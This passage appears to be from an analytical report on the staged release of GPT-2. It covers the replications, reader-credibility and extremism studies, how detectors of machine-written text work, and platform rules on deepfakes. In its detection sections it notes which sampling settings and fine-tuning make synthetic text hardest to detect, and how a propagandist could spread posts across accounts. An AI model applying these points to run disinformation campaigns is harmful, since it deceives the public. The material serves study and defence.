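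Nvidia did publish the code for training such a model, though. It sells the processors used for training, so it had a commercial interest in making training easy. Google had a similar interest because it rents out its own processors. Its cloud-computing team gave free computing time to several of the groups that copied GPT-2.

Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to cooperate than universities did. A company can block a paper, and it employs lawyers and press officers who worry about its reputation. A university has much less control over what its researchers put online, and almost none over what students do in their spare time.

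### The student who kept his model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had begun with no experience of this type of model or of Google's processors. The project took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google supplied the rest of the computing, which he later valued at about $43,000.

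Leahy told Shevlane that he had first seen OpenAI as a large organisation hoarding information. He also said that OpenAI had made GPT-2 mysterious and scary, and that making something off limits makes it more enticing to people like him.

Within a day of writing to OpenAI, Leahy had a call with Jack Clark, its policy director, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with examples from Russian disinformation. Afterwards Leahy took the danger more seriously but still leaned towards release.

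Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much harm, but he argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's requests for caution before then. Leahy agreed at once. Six days after his first post, he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private. A forum discussion of the post quotes it at length.

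Leahy's decision to keep his copy of GPT-2 private made little difference to security, because tests had shown that it was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. He wrote in an *Addendum* that he would still keep it private because it might help somebody build a better one and because releasing it would undermine his message. One sceptic on the forum suspected that he was keeping a failed copy private to save face. Others replied that he had invited objections before anyone knew of the flaw and had answered them seriously.

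OpenAI could take some encouragement from the episode, because a stranger with no obligation to the company had listened to its reasons. But persuading one student had taken a personal call and an outside ally, and OpenAI could not do that for everyone who might try the same thing.

### The copy that went online

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third GPT-2 model, two computer-science graduates at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, put a full-sized copy online for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports scores similar to the original's on most tests. Shevlane places the copy slightly below OpenAI's largest model and above its second-largest.

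Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen adapted the Grover team's published code. They had no previous experience of language modelling, which they gave as evidence that very many people could do the same.

They put the cost of training at about $50,000, and Google paid again. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used about ten times that much computing, most of it wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could train one for less than $10,000. He also said Google's team had asked them to publish quietly, since Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

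The two had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it, so OpenAI's restrictions had again helped to produce a copy. They had also e-mailed technical questions to the scientists who built the model and received no answer. They never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team, so the team had no chance to make the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

In September, the Grover team released the largest version of its model, and Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let users specify the style of the text. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI beforehand, but not OpenAI's policy team.

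### Why secrecy stopped working

In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy. The phrase comes from computer security, where it means relying on attackers not to know how a system works.

OpenAI had released much of that knowledge in February. The paper described the method, the training data came from the public web, and Leahy thought the published code was about 80% of what someone needed to copy the model. Copying it would still take some weeks of skilled work and a large computing bill. That would stop a prankster but not a government, and perhaps not an organised fraudster. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low or moderate ability.

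The computing cost of training GPT-2 also fell over time. By May 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest version on a single rented server for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could also have copied the model. That seems right, although Leahy's failure shows that following the method did not guarantee a good result.

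OpenAI acknowledged in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give people time to discuss it. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success by that standard. He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download something similar to the largest model.

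OpenAI withheld its own version for another 75 days after the Brown copy went online. The extra delay can have offered very little protection. OpenAI explained in November that it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

### Publicity, alarm or rehearsal

Researchers began arguing about the decision within hours. The next day Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only possible reason for withholding it was to attract media attention.

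Whether GPT-2 was special depended on which test people looked at. The usual measure was perplexity, which comes from the probability P that a model gives to a real passage of n words:

perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/n)

A model that gave every word in the passage a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower scores are better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48. One researcher joked on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous. On a test that requires a model to follow a long passage to predict a word, GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score about 1 or 2.

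The second result is more relevant to fake articles, which have to stay on the subject. Neither measures how much harm anyone could do.

Shevlane gives another reason for the suspicion. A lab that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming a breakthrough, and academics already felt that companies took too much credit for advances in AI. OpenAI could hardly have explained why it was withholding GPT-2 without seeming to boast.

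The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the most substantial criticism that February. It objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous assessment, and had let journalists try the full model while independent researchers could not check the claims. One resulting headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF did not say that withholding the model was necessarily wrong, but it feared that other companies would use the precedent as an excuse to publish less. It wanted OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult outsiders before making such decisions.

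EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, because nobody could patch the problem and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. The staged releases later addressed the complaint about the date, and the August report partly addressed the one about evidence. Most researchers still had to wait for each public release, so the complaint about access remained.

Cohen, like the Grover team, argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. His own project supports the point that withholding did little to slow copying. How much it slowed useful countermeasures depends on how well detectors work outside the laboratory and whether websites would use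 them.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the staged release in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an appeal for openness. Zelikman was most worried about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. When somebody flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording exposed them. A program like GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Zelikman predicted that a copy would appear within months and conceded that governments and large corporations could build one at any time, but argued that the field needed practice on "lower-consequence examples" before harder cases arrived.

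Clark made the same case to MIT Technology Review. He said AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and since none existed, OpenAI was creating one. Some people who doubted the security benefits accepted this argument. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to copy for a staged release to be useful, but that the approach might set a precedent.

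The value of a rehearsal is the best argument for what OpenAI did, because it holds even if GPT-2 was harmless. But a rehearsal still has drawbacks. Developers who might have built something useful had to wait, and Nick Cammarata of OpenAI told Zelikman that this made him sad. If the model then seems tame, people may also take the next warning less seriously. And this rehearsal took place in front of the world's press, which is partly why GPT-2 attracted Leahy.

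The staged release of GPT-2 had some effect as a precedent. In early 2020, Google and Microsoft kept the weights of new language models private. Google cited safety and bias, and Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to the risks of generated text. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and told Shevlane that it had learned of uses it had not foreseen. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep expensive models private, so it is hard to say how much of this later caution was due to GPT-2.

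### What "no strong evidence of misuse" can show

With the final release in November, OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. At least three explanations are possible. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, the delay may have kept it from people who would have misused it, or somebody may have misused it without OpenAI noticing.

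The table uses invented numbers to show how little the finding helps in choosing between these three explanations. It includes a fourth, in which many amateurs were openly misusing GPT-2, and treats all four as equally likely at the start. The second column is a guess at how likely the forums were to look quiet under each explanation. The third column is that guess divided by the sum of all four guesses.

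| Explanation | Chance of quiet forums | Probability after finding them quiet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 was not worth misusing | 95% | 35% |
| The delay held attackers back | 90% | 33% |
| Capable groups misused it unseen | 80% | 29% |
| Many amateurs misused it openly | 10% | 4% |

The monitoring nearly rules out the fourth explanation, which is useful because OpenAI had feared a wave of amateur spam and abuse, among other things. It does little to show which of the other three explanations is right.

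Events after the release are more informative. If the delay had been holding attackers back, misuse should have increased once they could download a full-sized model. But when Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol searched criminal forums in 2020, they still found little serious interest in AI. This is some evidence against the second explanation and for the first. It has almost no bearing on the third, because state-backed groups don't advertise on criminal forums either.

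The delay could also have helped by giving defenders time to prepare. They used some of that time to build detectors and study readers, but OpenAI did not consider its own detector good enough to use without human judgment and other evidence, such as patterns of account activity.

In a 2024 essay, Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, compared the decision to betting on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, and especially against giving governments powers they would be reluctant to return. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI systematically.

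## Measuring whether GPT-2 text could deceive people and detectors

OpenAI could monitor forums to learn whether people were discussing misuse of GPT-2, but not how well the misuse would work. Testing that meant showing the model's text to readers and running it through detection software. OpenAI's partners at Cornell and Middlebury did some of this work during the staged release, and OpenAI and other laboratories built detectors. These groups learned a good deal about how credible the text seemed and how easily software could recognise it, but much less about whether it changed readers' minds.

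### Fake news about a North Korean ship

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, ran the reader studies with Miles McCain, the founder of an organisation called Politiwatch. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of their Foreign Affairs article, describes the first study. They gave the version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The model wrote 20 continuations, and Kreps and McCain picked the three most convincing.

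About 500 people then read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the real article or one of the three continuations. Of those who saw the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 58% to 72% for the three synthetic versions. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, as did a similar proportion of those who read the least credible synthetic version.

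The chosen texts still contained strange mistakes. One described a congressman as the chairman of the "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another said that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Kreps and McCain later reported the study in a journal article with Miles Brundage of OpenAI (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*). The article's appendix lists both mistakes among those the researchers tried to filter out, yet both appear in the texts it prints as the ones respondents read. More than half of the readers of each text found it credible anyway.

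Kreps and McCain deliberately chose GPT-2's best texts, because a real campaign would do the same. They imagined a propagandist writing a false opening and having GPT-2 write the rest, but their respondents read a true opening by professional journalists. The study tested whether GPT-2 could continue a real story without making it less believable, which is easier than making people believe an invented one.

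When Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the two larger models, about 75% of readers found the hand-picked texts credible, compared with an average of 66% for the 355-million-parameter model. Solaiman and colleagues describe the larger models' results as statistically similar to those for real Times articles.

### The scores behind the final release

Picking the best three texts out of 20 hides how much bad text a model produces. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran a second kind of test without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program deleted advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished final sentences. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the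 three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-weight model, 6.72 for the 774-million-weight model and 6.91 for the largest.

Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so subtracting 2 gives a scale from 1 to 10. On that basis, a score of 6.91 means a total of 8.91, or an average rating of 2.97, where 3 stood for "somewhat" believable, accurate or clear. It does not mean that 69% of readers believed the story. The gap of 0.19 between the two largest models averages about 0.06 points per question.

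OpenAI cited that small gap in November as a reason to release the largest model. Anybody could already download the second largest, so the decision depended on how much more harm the largest would make possible. This reasoning was sensible, but the evidence was thin. The difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. They also tested the models one after another and did not assign readers to them at random, so the groups may have differed slightly. Nobody in this test read a genuine article or a fake written by a person, so the score of 6.91 can't be compared with one for human writing.

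Average scores may also understate how much the largest model would help a propagandist, who could pick its best stories. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the model's advantage lay mostly in those stories. Nineteen readers gave its stories full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second-largest model, though a gap of five readers could be chance.

The test also came late. It showed that the larger jump in credibility was between the 355-million-weight and 774-million-weight models, but OpenAI had released the 774-million-weight model two months earlier. A developer who compares each model only with the one already public can approve a long series of small steps without considering whether their combined effect is acceptable.

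### Credible stories and unchanged minds

Kreps and McCain also asked people to explain their ratings. One reader complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Another described a story from the same model as "academic with sources". Several suspected that the stories were fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written them. Many noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

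Kreps and colleagues concluded that people largely cannot tell AI-generated text from human text. The two North Korea experiments support a narrower claim, because participants judged whether a story was credible, not who had written it. A reader could correctly guess that a machine wrote a story and still find it believable.

Another experiment, on immigration, came closer to measuring persuasion. GPT-2 continued stories from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, and some readers first saw a warning that the article might be false. Party loyalty affected which stories people found credible, and the warning increased doubt more in some groups than in others. But the stories did little to change readers' views on policy. Republicans favoured a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they read.

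This result is only partly reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russian operators in 2016 wanted to harden Americans' existing opinions more than to change them. A propagandist might also produce so much noise that people stop paying attention to news at all. A survey in which each person reads one article cannot test either effect. It also cannot show what people would do, since respondents only said whether they would share a story.

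### Imitating extremists

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, who study terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, noted that extremists often try to swamp the discussion under a popular video or forum post. Text for that purpose needs the right slant but only a rough connection to the subject, and it may not need to convince the general public.

Their 2019 study, which Solaiman and colleagues include in their report, used four copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on texts from a different ideology: the manifestos of white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist writings. The researchers generated about 50 passages from each copy and checked whether they stayed true to the intended ideology.

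There is no accepted scale for ideology, so they measured vocabulary. One measure, called tf-idf, scores each word in a document:

tf-idf = (how often the word appears in the document) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

A word scores highly if it appears often in one document and rarely in the others, and scores zero if it appears in every document. The ten highest-scoring words for each model fitted its ideology, while those for ordinary GPT-2 covered a mixture of subjects. The researchers also used software that groups texts by the words they share. It separated the passages fairly cleanly, although the white-supremacist group was harder to recognise from its most typical words, such as "people", "world" and "european".

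Both methods ignore word order, so shuffling the words in a passage would not change its scores. The scores show that GPT-2 had picked up each group's vocabulary, which is what fine-tuning should do, but not that it could argue a case. A model could also have scored well by copying its sources, and the researchers report no test for that.

The researchers' own reading of the passages is better evidence. They found the arguments mostly consistent, with some lapses. In one lapse, the white-supremacist model generated a call for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because its training data included a manifesto whose writer set out anti-Christian arguments in order to rebut them. No outside readers judged the passages in this first study, though the team planned a survey.

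A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, and the resulting model could write only in the style of a manifesto. With GPT-3, the researchers could skip fine-tuning by putting a few examples in the prompt.

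When researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, it gave neutral answers, including that there was no evidence that the anonymous figure behind the theory was a military intelligence official. After they added three sample answers in the voice of a believer, it answered the same questions like a believer. It could also imitate a neo-Nazi forum, with several participants holding slightly different views, and write antisemitic comments in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

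This is good evidence that extremist text had become easier to produce, since a person with access to GPT-3 no longer needed technical skill or a large collection of source material. McGuffie and Newhouse had much less evidence that the text would radicalise anyone. They printed only results from their first or second attempt, which limited cherry-picking, and compared them with features of online radicalisation identified in earlier research, such as a strong group identity. But they judged the results themselves and recommended surveying readers as a next step. They also thought extremists' distrust of outsiders might make synthetic text less effective.

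### Six propaganda tasks for GPT-3

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested a wider range of propaganda in their 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which covers six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial, and needed little human help. It was also good at expanding a headline into a story, especially after fine-tuning. In a small test, it rewrote news articles with a different slant reasonably well. It easily imitated the style of QAnon posts, though CSET could not tell how potential followers would respond. With a human editor, it took minutes to produce messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, and these often used stereotypes and racist language. CSET noted that GPT-3's tendencies to lose focus and take extreme positions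 mattered less in propaganda than in other writing.

The sixth task was persuasion. GPT-3 wrote short messages about two issues, withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China, and people chose which ones to use. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five of the messages.

The two studies used different kinds of text, which may explain why CSET's result seems to contradict the Cornell finding that synthetic news barely changed opinions. Kreps and colleagues used GPT-2 news stories that were not written to argue for a policy, on a subject that already divided the parties. CSET used messages that were written to persuade and selected by people, on a question that many Americans had probably thought about less. Neither result shows how long a change of opinion lasts or whether it persists after people see opposing messages.

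CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help the people in a disinformation campaign write far more but would not replace all of them. It considered its results a low estimate because a government with more money and fewer scruples could do better.

### How software recognises GPT-2's writing

Software might recognise synthetic text even when readers cannot. OpenAI's simplest detector scored single words and word pairs with tf-idf and was trained to identify the combinations typical of GPT-2. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of web pages and GPT-2 samples, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

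The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its words. The model gives each possible next word a probability, but the person running it decides how to use those probabilities:

- **Temperature** (T) makes the choice more or less adventurous. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.
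- **Top-k sampling** considers only the k most probable words, for example the top 40.
- **Nucleus sampling** considers the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 96%. The set is small when the next word is obvious and large when it is not.

| Detector | Text it examined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | Smallest GPT-2, temperature 1 | 88% |
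| Word and word-pair counts | Largest GPT-2, temperature 1 | 74% |
| Word and word-pair counts | Smallest GPT-2, top 40 words | 97% |
| Word and word-pair counts | Largest GPT-2, top 40 words | 93% |
| Largest GPT-2, judging by total probability | GPT-2 text, top 40 words | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Largest GPT-2 | about 95% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, and text from top-k sampling was easier. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, explain why restricting the choice of words leaves a trace. Suppose that a generator uses only the words in the top 96% of its probability. A person writing naturally will stay within that range about 96% of the time at each word. The chance of doing so for all of a 500-word article is

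0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014

or about one in 700 million. An article with no unlikely words at all is therefore suspicious, at least to a detector that has a similar idea of which words are unlikely.

A propagandist could remove the restriction on which words the generator can choose, but the text would then show different signs of machine generation. The generator sometimes picks a very unlikely word, the next words have to follow from it, and the text drifts further from normal English as it gets longer. Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest with a moderate restriction, when the generator chose only from the most likely words that together held roughly 94% to 98% of the probability.

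Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and others in which human judges found text generated with top-k sampling the hardest to recognise as machine-written, though it is among the easiest for software to detect. A propagandist who wants to fool both people and software therefore has to compromise on how the text is sampled.

OpenAI's best detector adapted RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. It was about 95% accurate, but this depended on which GPT-2 samples it was trained on. A version trained only on top-k samples from the largest GPT-2 was 99% accurate on other top-k samples from that model, but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on samples the model produced at temperature 1. Training on nucleus samples gave much more consistent results. When those samples came from the largest model, accuracy was at least 94%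 on all three kinds of text.

The detector also needed about 70 English words to pass 90% accuracy, more than many social media posts contain. Attackers could make text harder to detect by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews and left the detection method unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%.

GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and two colleagues, helps people detect generated text themselves by showing how predictable each word in a passage is. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of untrained readers from 54% to 72%.

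### Why most accusations could be false

OpenAI measured the 95% accuracy on a test in which half the texts were synthetic. The proportion on a real website in 2019 was presumably far lower, so a larger share of the texts flagged there would probably have been written by people.

Suppose that 1% of posts are synthetic and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are synthetic, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are human, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, or 495. The share of flagged posts that are really synthetic is

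95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five out of six accusations would be false. The next table repeats the calculation for better detectors.

| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Human posts wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 1 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Raising its accuracy from 95% to 99% would still leave half of the accusations false.

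The Middlebury team tried an existing detector on their generated extremist passages. It caught only a small percentage of them, but it correctly identified human text nearly 100% of the time. The team argued that such a detector is still useful to a platform that judges whole accounts rather than single passages, because if it flags even 1% or 2% of the text from one account or network, an expert has grounds for suspicion.

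A detector that misses most synthetic posts can still identify automated accounts if it rarely flags human posts. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a detector flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.01% of human posts, and that each account has 500 posts. An automated account will collect about ten flags. A human account will collect 0.05 on average, so nearly all human accounts will have none. If the platform investigates every account with at least three flags, it will catch more than 99% of the automated accounts and investigate only about one in 50,000 of the human ones. Even if just 1% of all accounts are automated, nearly all the accounts it investigates will be automated.

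The calculation depends on a very low false-alarm rate. If the detector flagged 1% of human posts, an ordinary account would collect about five flags, and the rule would misclassify most people. Middlebury's sample was too small to show that the true rate was close to 0.01%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but someone whose writing is formulaic might trigger the detector repeatedly. A careful propagandist could also spread the posts over many accounts, which is one reason platforms look at account metadata, such as shared internet addresses.

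### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Middlebury tested the detector Grover, which Zellers and colleagues had built both to write fake news and to detect it. The largest of its three versions had 1.5 billion weights, as many as the largest GPT-2. Zellers's team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, and estimated the cost at $25,000 for computing and $10,000 for collecting the data. Grover could write an article to match a headline, date, author and publication specified by the user.

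Paid readers rated how trustworthy each article's source seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news articles. But when it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, the average score rose from 2.19 to 2.42. The question was mainly about style, so the most likely explanation is that Grover had learned to sound like a professional newspaper. The ratings do not show whether readers believed the claims.

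Zellers and colleagues built a detector by taking a copy of Grover from slightly earlier in its training and fine-tuning it to tell human-written articles from machine-written ones, using 5,000 examples of each. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best competing detectors. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that keeping generators private would leave defenders with few options.

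The detailed results support that argument less strongly than the headline figure does. Part of Grover's lead came from its size, since the rival models were much smaller. Against the largest generator, the middle-sized Grover detector scored 80%, compared with 70% for a version of GPT-2 of the same size and 68% for a similar-sized version of BERT, another language model. The results also mean that an attacker has an advantage if their model is larger than the defender's.

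The 92% result also depended on the defender having thousands of the attacker's articles. With only a few, accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding thousands of articles from a weaker version of Grover raised it to about 78%. This is the strongest argument for release, because a defender with even a weaker version of the attacker's model can generate as many examples as needed.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helps defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is foolproof. They also disputed the technical claim, because in their tests RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity did. A defender might therefore need examples of a generator's writing but not the generator itself. OpenAI had published such examples for all four sizes of GPT-2 by May 2019.

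Defenders need more than a fixed collection of examples, because RoBERTa failed on text produced with unfamiliar sampling settings and attackers can also fine-tune the model. OpenAI's demonstration version of GPT-2, which the Grover team had turned down, did not offer text from enough different settings. A service that let approved researchers change the sampling and fine-tune the model would meet most of their needs without giving everyone the weights, but it would not help defenders whom the developer refused to approve.

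### Persuasion and detection by 2026

PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a later study of a website from a real campaign that began using AI partway through its existence. Researchers randomly assigned 880 American adults to read articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine published either before or after the change. They found no significant difference in how much readers agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site. The variety of subjects on the site nearly doubled after it began using AI, which made it look more like a genuine news outlet.

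AI apparently let the propagandists broaden their output without making their articles less convincing, but there is no sign that it made them more convincing. This fits CSET's forecast that the main gain would be in scale. The study does not show how many people the site reached outside the experiment or how it affected them.

This result and the experiments behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI-generated content was as persuasive as human writing, largely settle Kreps and McCain's 2019 question of whether synthetic text can be as credible as human text. It is still uncertain how much political influence a campaign gains by producing such text more cheaply.

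The detection figures from 2019 apply to GPT-2, not to the models of 2026. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew. Solaiman and colleagues also pointed out that if a generator matched human writing perfectly, there would be nothing in the text to detect.

If many people used AI for ordinary writing, knowing that a machine wrote a post would also reveal little about whether it was meant to deceive. If half of all posts involved AI, a detector that was still 95% accurate would be right about 95% of the posts it flagged, so the earlier problem of false accusations would mostly disappear. But most of the flagged posts would come from people who had used AI to translate a sentence or correct their grammar.

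It may be more useful to detect deception than machine authorship. Heiding and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could identify phishing e-mails, a skill that is useful whoever wrote them. In 2021, CSET similarly recommended acting against the fake accounts that spread propaganda, because GPT-3's writing was already too hard to tell apart from human writing.

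## Platform rules and enforcement against synthetic media

Large platforms were already acting against fake accounts when CSET recommended doing so in 2021. Their trust-and-safety staff sometimes care whether AI made a post, but that rarely determines whether the post breaks a rule.

### From a rule to an appeal

If someone posts a sexual video with a stranger's face swapped into it, the platform needs a rule that hundreds of moderators can apply in the same way. "No harmful fakes" is too vague, so staff have to define which images count, whose permission matters and what the penalties are.

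Platforms then have to find videos that break the rule. The person whose face appears in a video may report it, or a classifier trained on earlier violations may give it a high score at upload. Staff may also notice the account first, perhaps because it posted the same link in fifty groups within a minute. A moderator compares the video with the rule and chooses a response, which can be a warning label, reduced circulation, deletion or a ban. The poster can usually appeal, and repeated successful appeals suggest that the rule or the classifier is faulty.

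After deleting a video, a platform can keep a hash, a short code computed from the file, and block later uploads with the same code. Some hashes still match after small edits. But hash matching finds only copies of material that someone has already judged, so it misses new face swaps.

A perfect detector of AI-made video would still leave moderators with most of their work, because the pixels don't show whether the person agreed to appear. In early 2018, for example, one enthusiast was using face-swapping software to put his wife into scenes from Hollywood films. The detector would flag those clips but miss a pornographic picture faked with Photoshop.

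### The sexual deepfakes of 2017 and 2018

The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name posted the first ones in late 2017. By mid-January 2018, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, other users had built FakeApp, which let people make deepfakes without knowing how to program. The app needed a video and about 500 photographs of the victim's face, which are easy to collect for an actress.

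Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter banned deepfake porn videos within about a week. Reddit followed on 7 February 2018 with a rule against sexual images posted without the subject's permission, "including depictions that have been faked". It also closed the main deepfakes forum, which had more than 91,000 subscribers, as BBC News' *Reddit bans deepfake porn videos* reported.

Reddit's rule did not mention AI, so the site also closed Celebfakes, whose members had been sharing faked still pictures for about seven years. It left open a forum about FakeApp and another for clips without nudity. This was a sensible place to draw the line, but the ban also seems to have owed much to publicity, since Celebfakes had survived until journalists began writing about the newer deepfakes forum.

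Enforcement was harder. Reddit said it would rely on "first-party reports", according to The Week's *Deepfakes*, meaning reports from the people depicted, who know whether they consented but have to discover a video before they can report it. Most of the files were on other companies' servers, and Reddit supplied the links and the audience. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that members had already set up new Discord channels and their own websites. People who made deepfakes still had the software after the ban closed their largest meeting place.

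### Two rules for political fakes

Fake videos and images of politicians usually raise concerns about deception rather than consent. Facebook and Twitter published rules on deceptive synthetic media in early 2020, before that year's US presidential election.

Facebook (2020) set a rule to remove videos that were produced by AI and would probably mislead an ordinary viewer into thinking somebody had said words they never said. The rule exempted parody and videos edited only to cut words or change their order. Independent fact-checkers could still review videos the rule did not cover. If they rated a video false, Facebook reduced its circulation and attached a warning.

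Twitter published a draft rule in 2019 and received more than 6,500 responses. Nearly nine in ten respondents accepted warning labels, but only 55% of US respondents thought it acceptable to remove all misleading altered media. People chose whether to respond, so the samples were not representative. Roth and Achuthan announced the final rule for Twitter in February 2020. It had three tests: whether the material was significantly altered or fabricated, whether the post was deceptive, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter would normally label material that met the first test and could remove material that met all three.

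The table applies both texts to the same cases.

| Case | Facebook, January 2020 | Twitter, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI video of a politician saying invented words | Remove | Label, or remove if serious harm is likely |
| AI video of a politician doing something invented | Leave to fact-checkers | Label, or remove if serious harm is likely |
| Real recording slowed to make the speaker sound drunk | Leave to fact-checkers | Usually label |
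| Real footage with a false caption | Leave to fact-checkers | Decide case by case |
| AI parody | Exempt | Depends on whether the post makes the alteration clear |
| Face-swapped pornography | Remove under the nudity rule | Treat under the nudity rule |

In 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, to make her seem to slur her words. Facebook left it up, and Newcomb (2020) pointed out in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game* that the new rule would still have allowed it because it was not made with AI. Yoel Roth of Twitter told reporters that Twitter would generally label the video, according to Sophos' *Twitter bans deepfakes but only those likely to cause harm*.

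Facebook's rule on manipulated video covered only clips that made people appear to say words they had not said, and this condition caused trouble for years. *Altered Video of President Biden*, from Facebook's parent company Meta, applies the condition to a clip edited without AI to make an innocent moment between Biden and his adult granddaughter look like groping. Meta left the clip up because it misrepresented what Biden did, not what he said. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the rule permitted the clip but called the rule incoherent. Meta began labelling AI-made material more widely that year.

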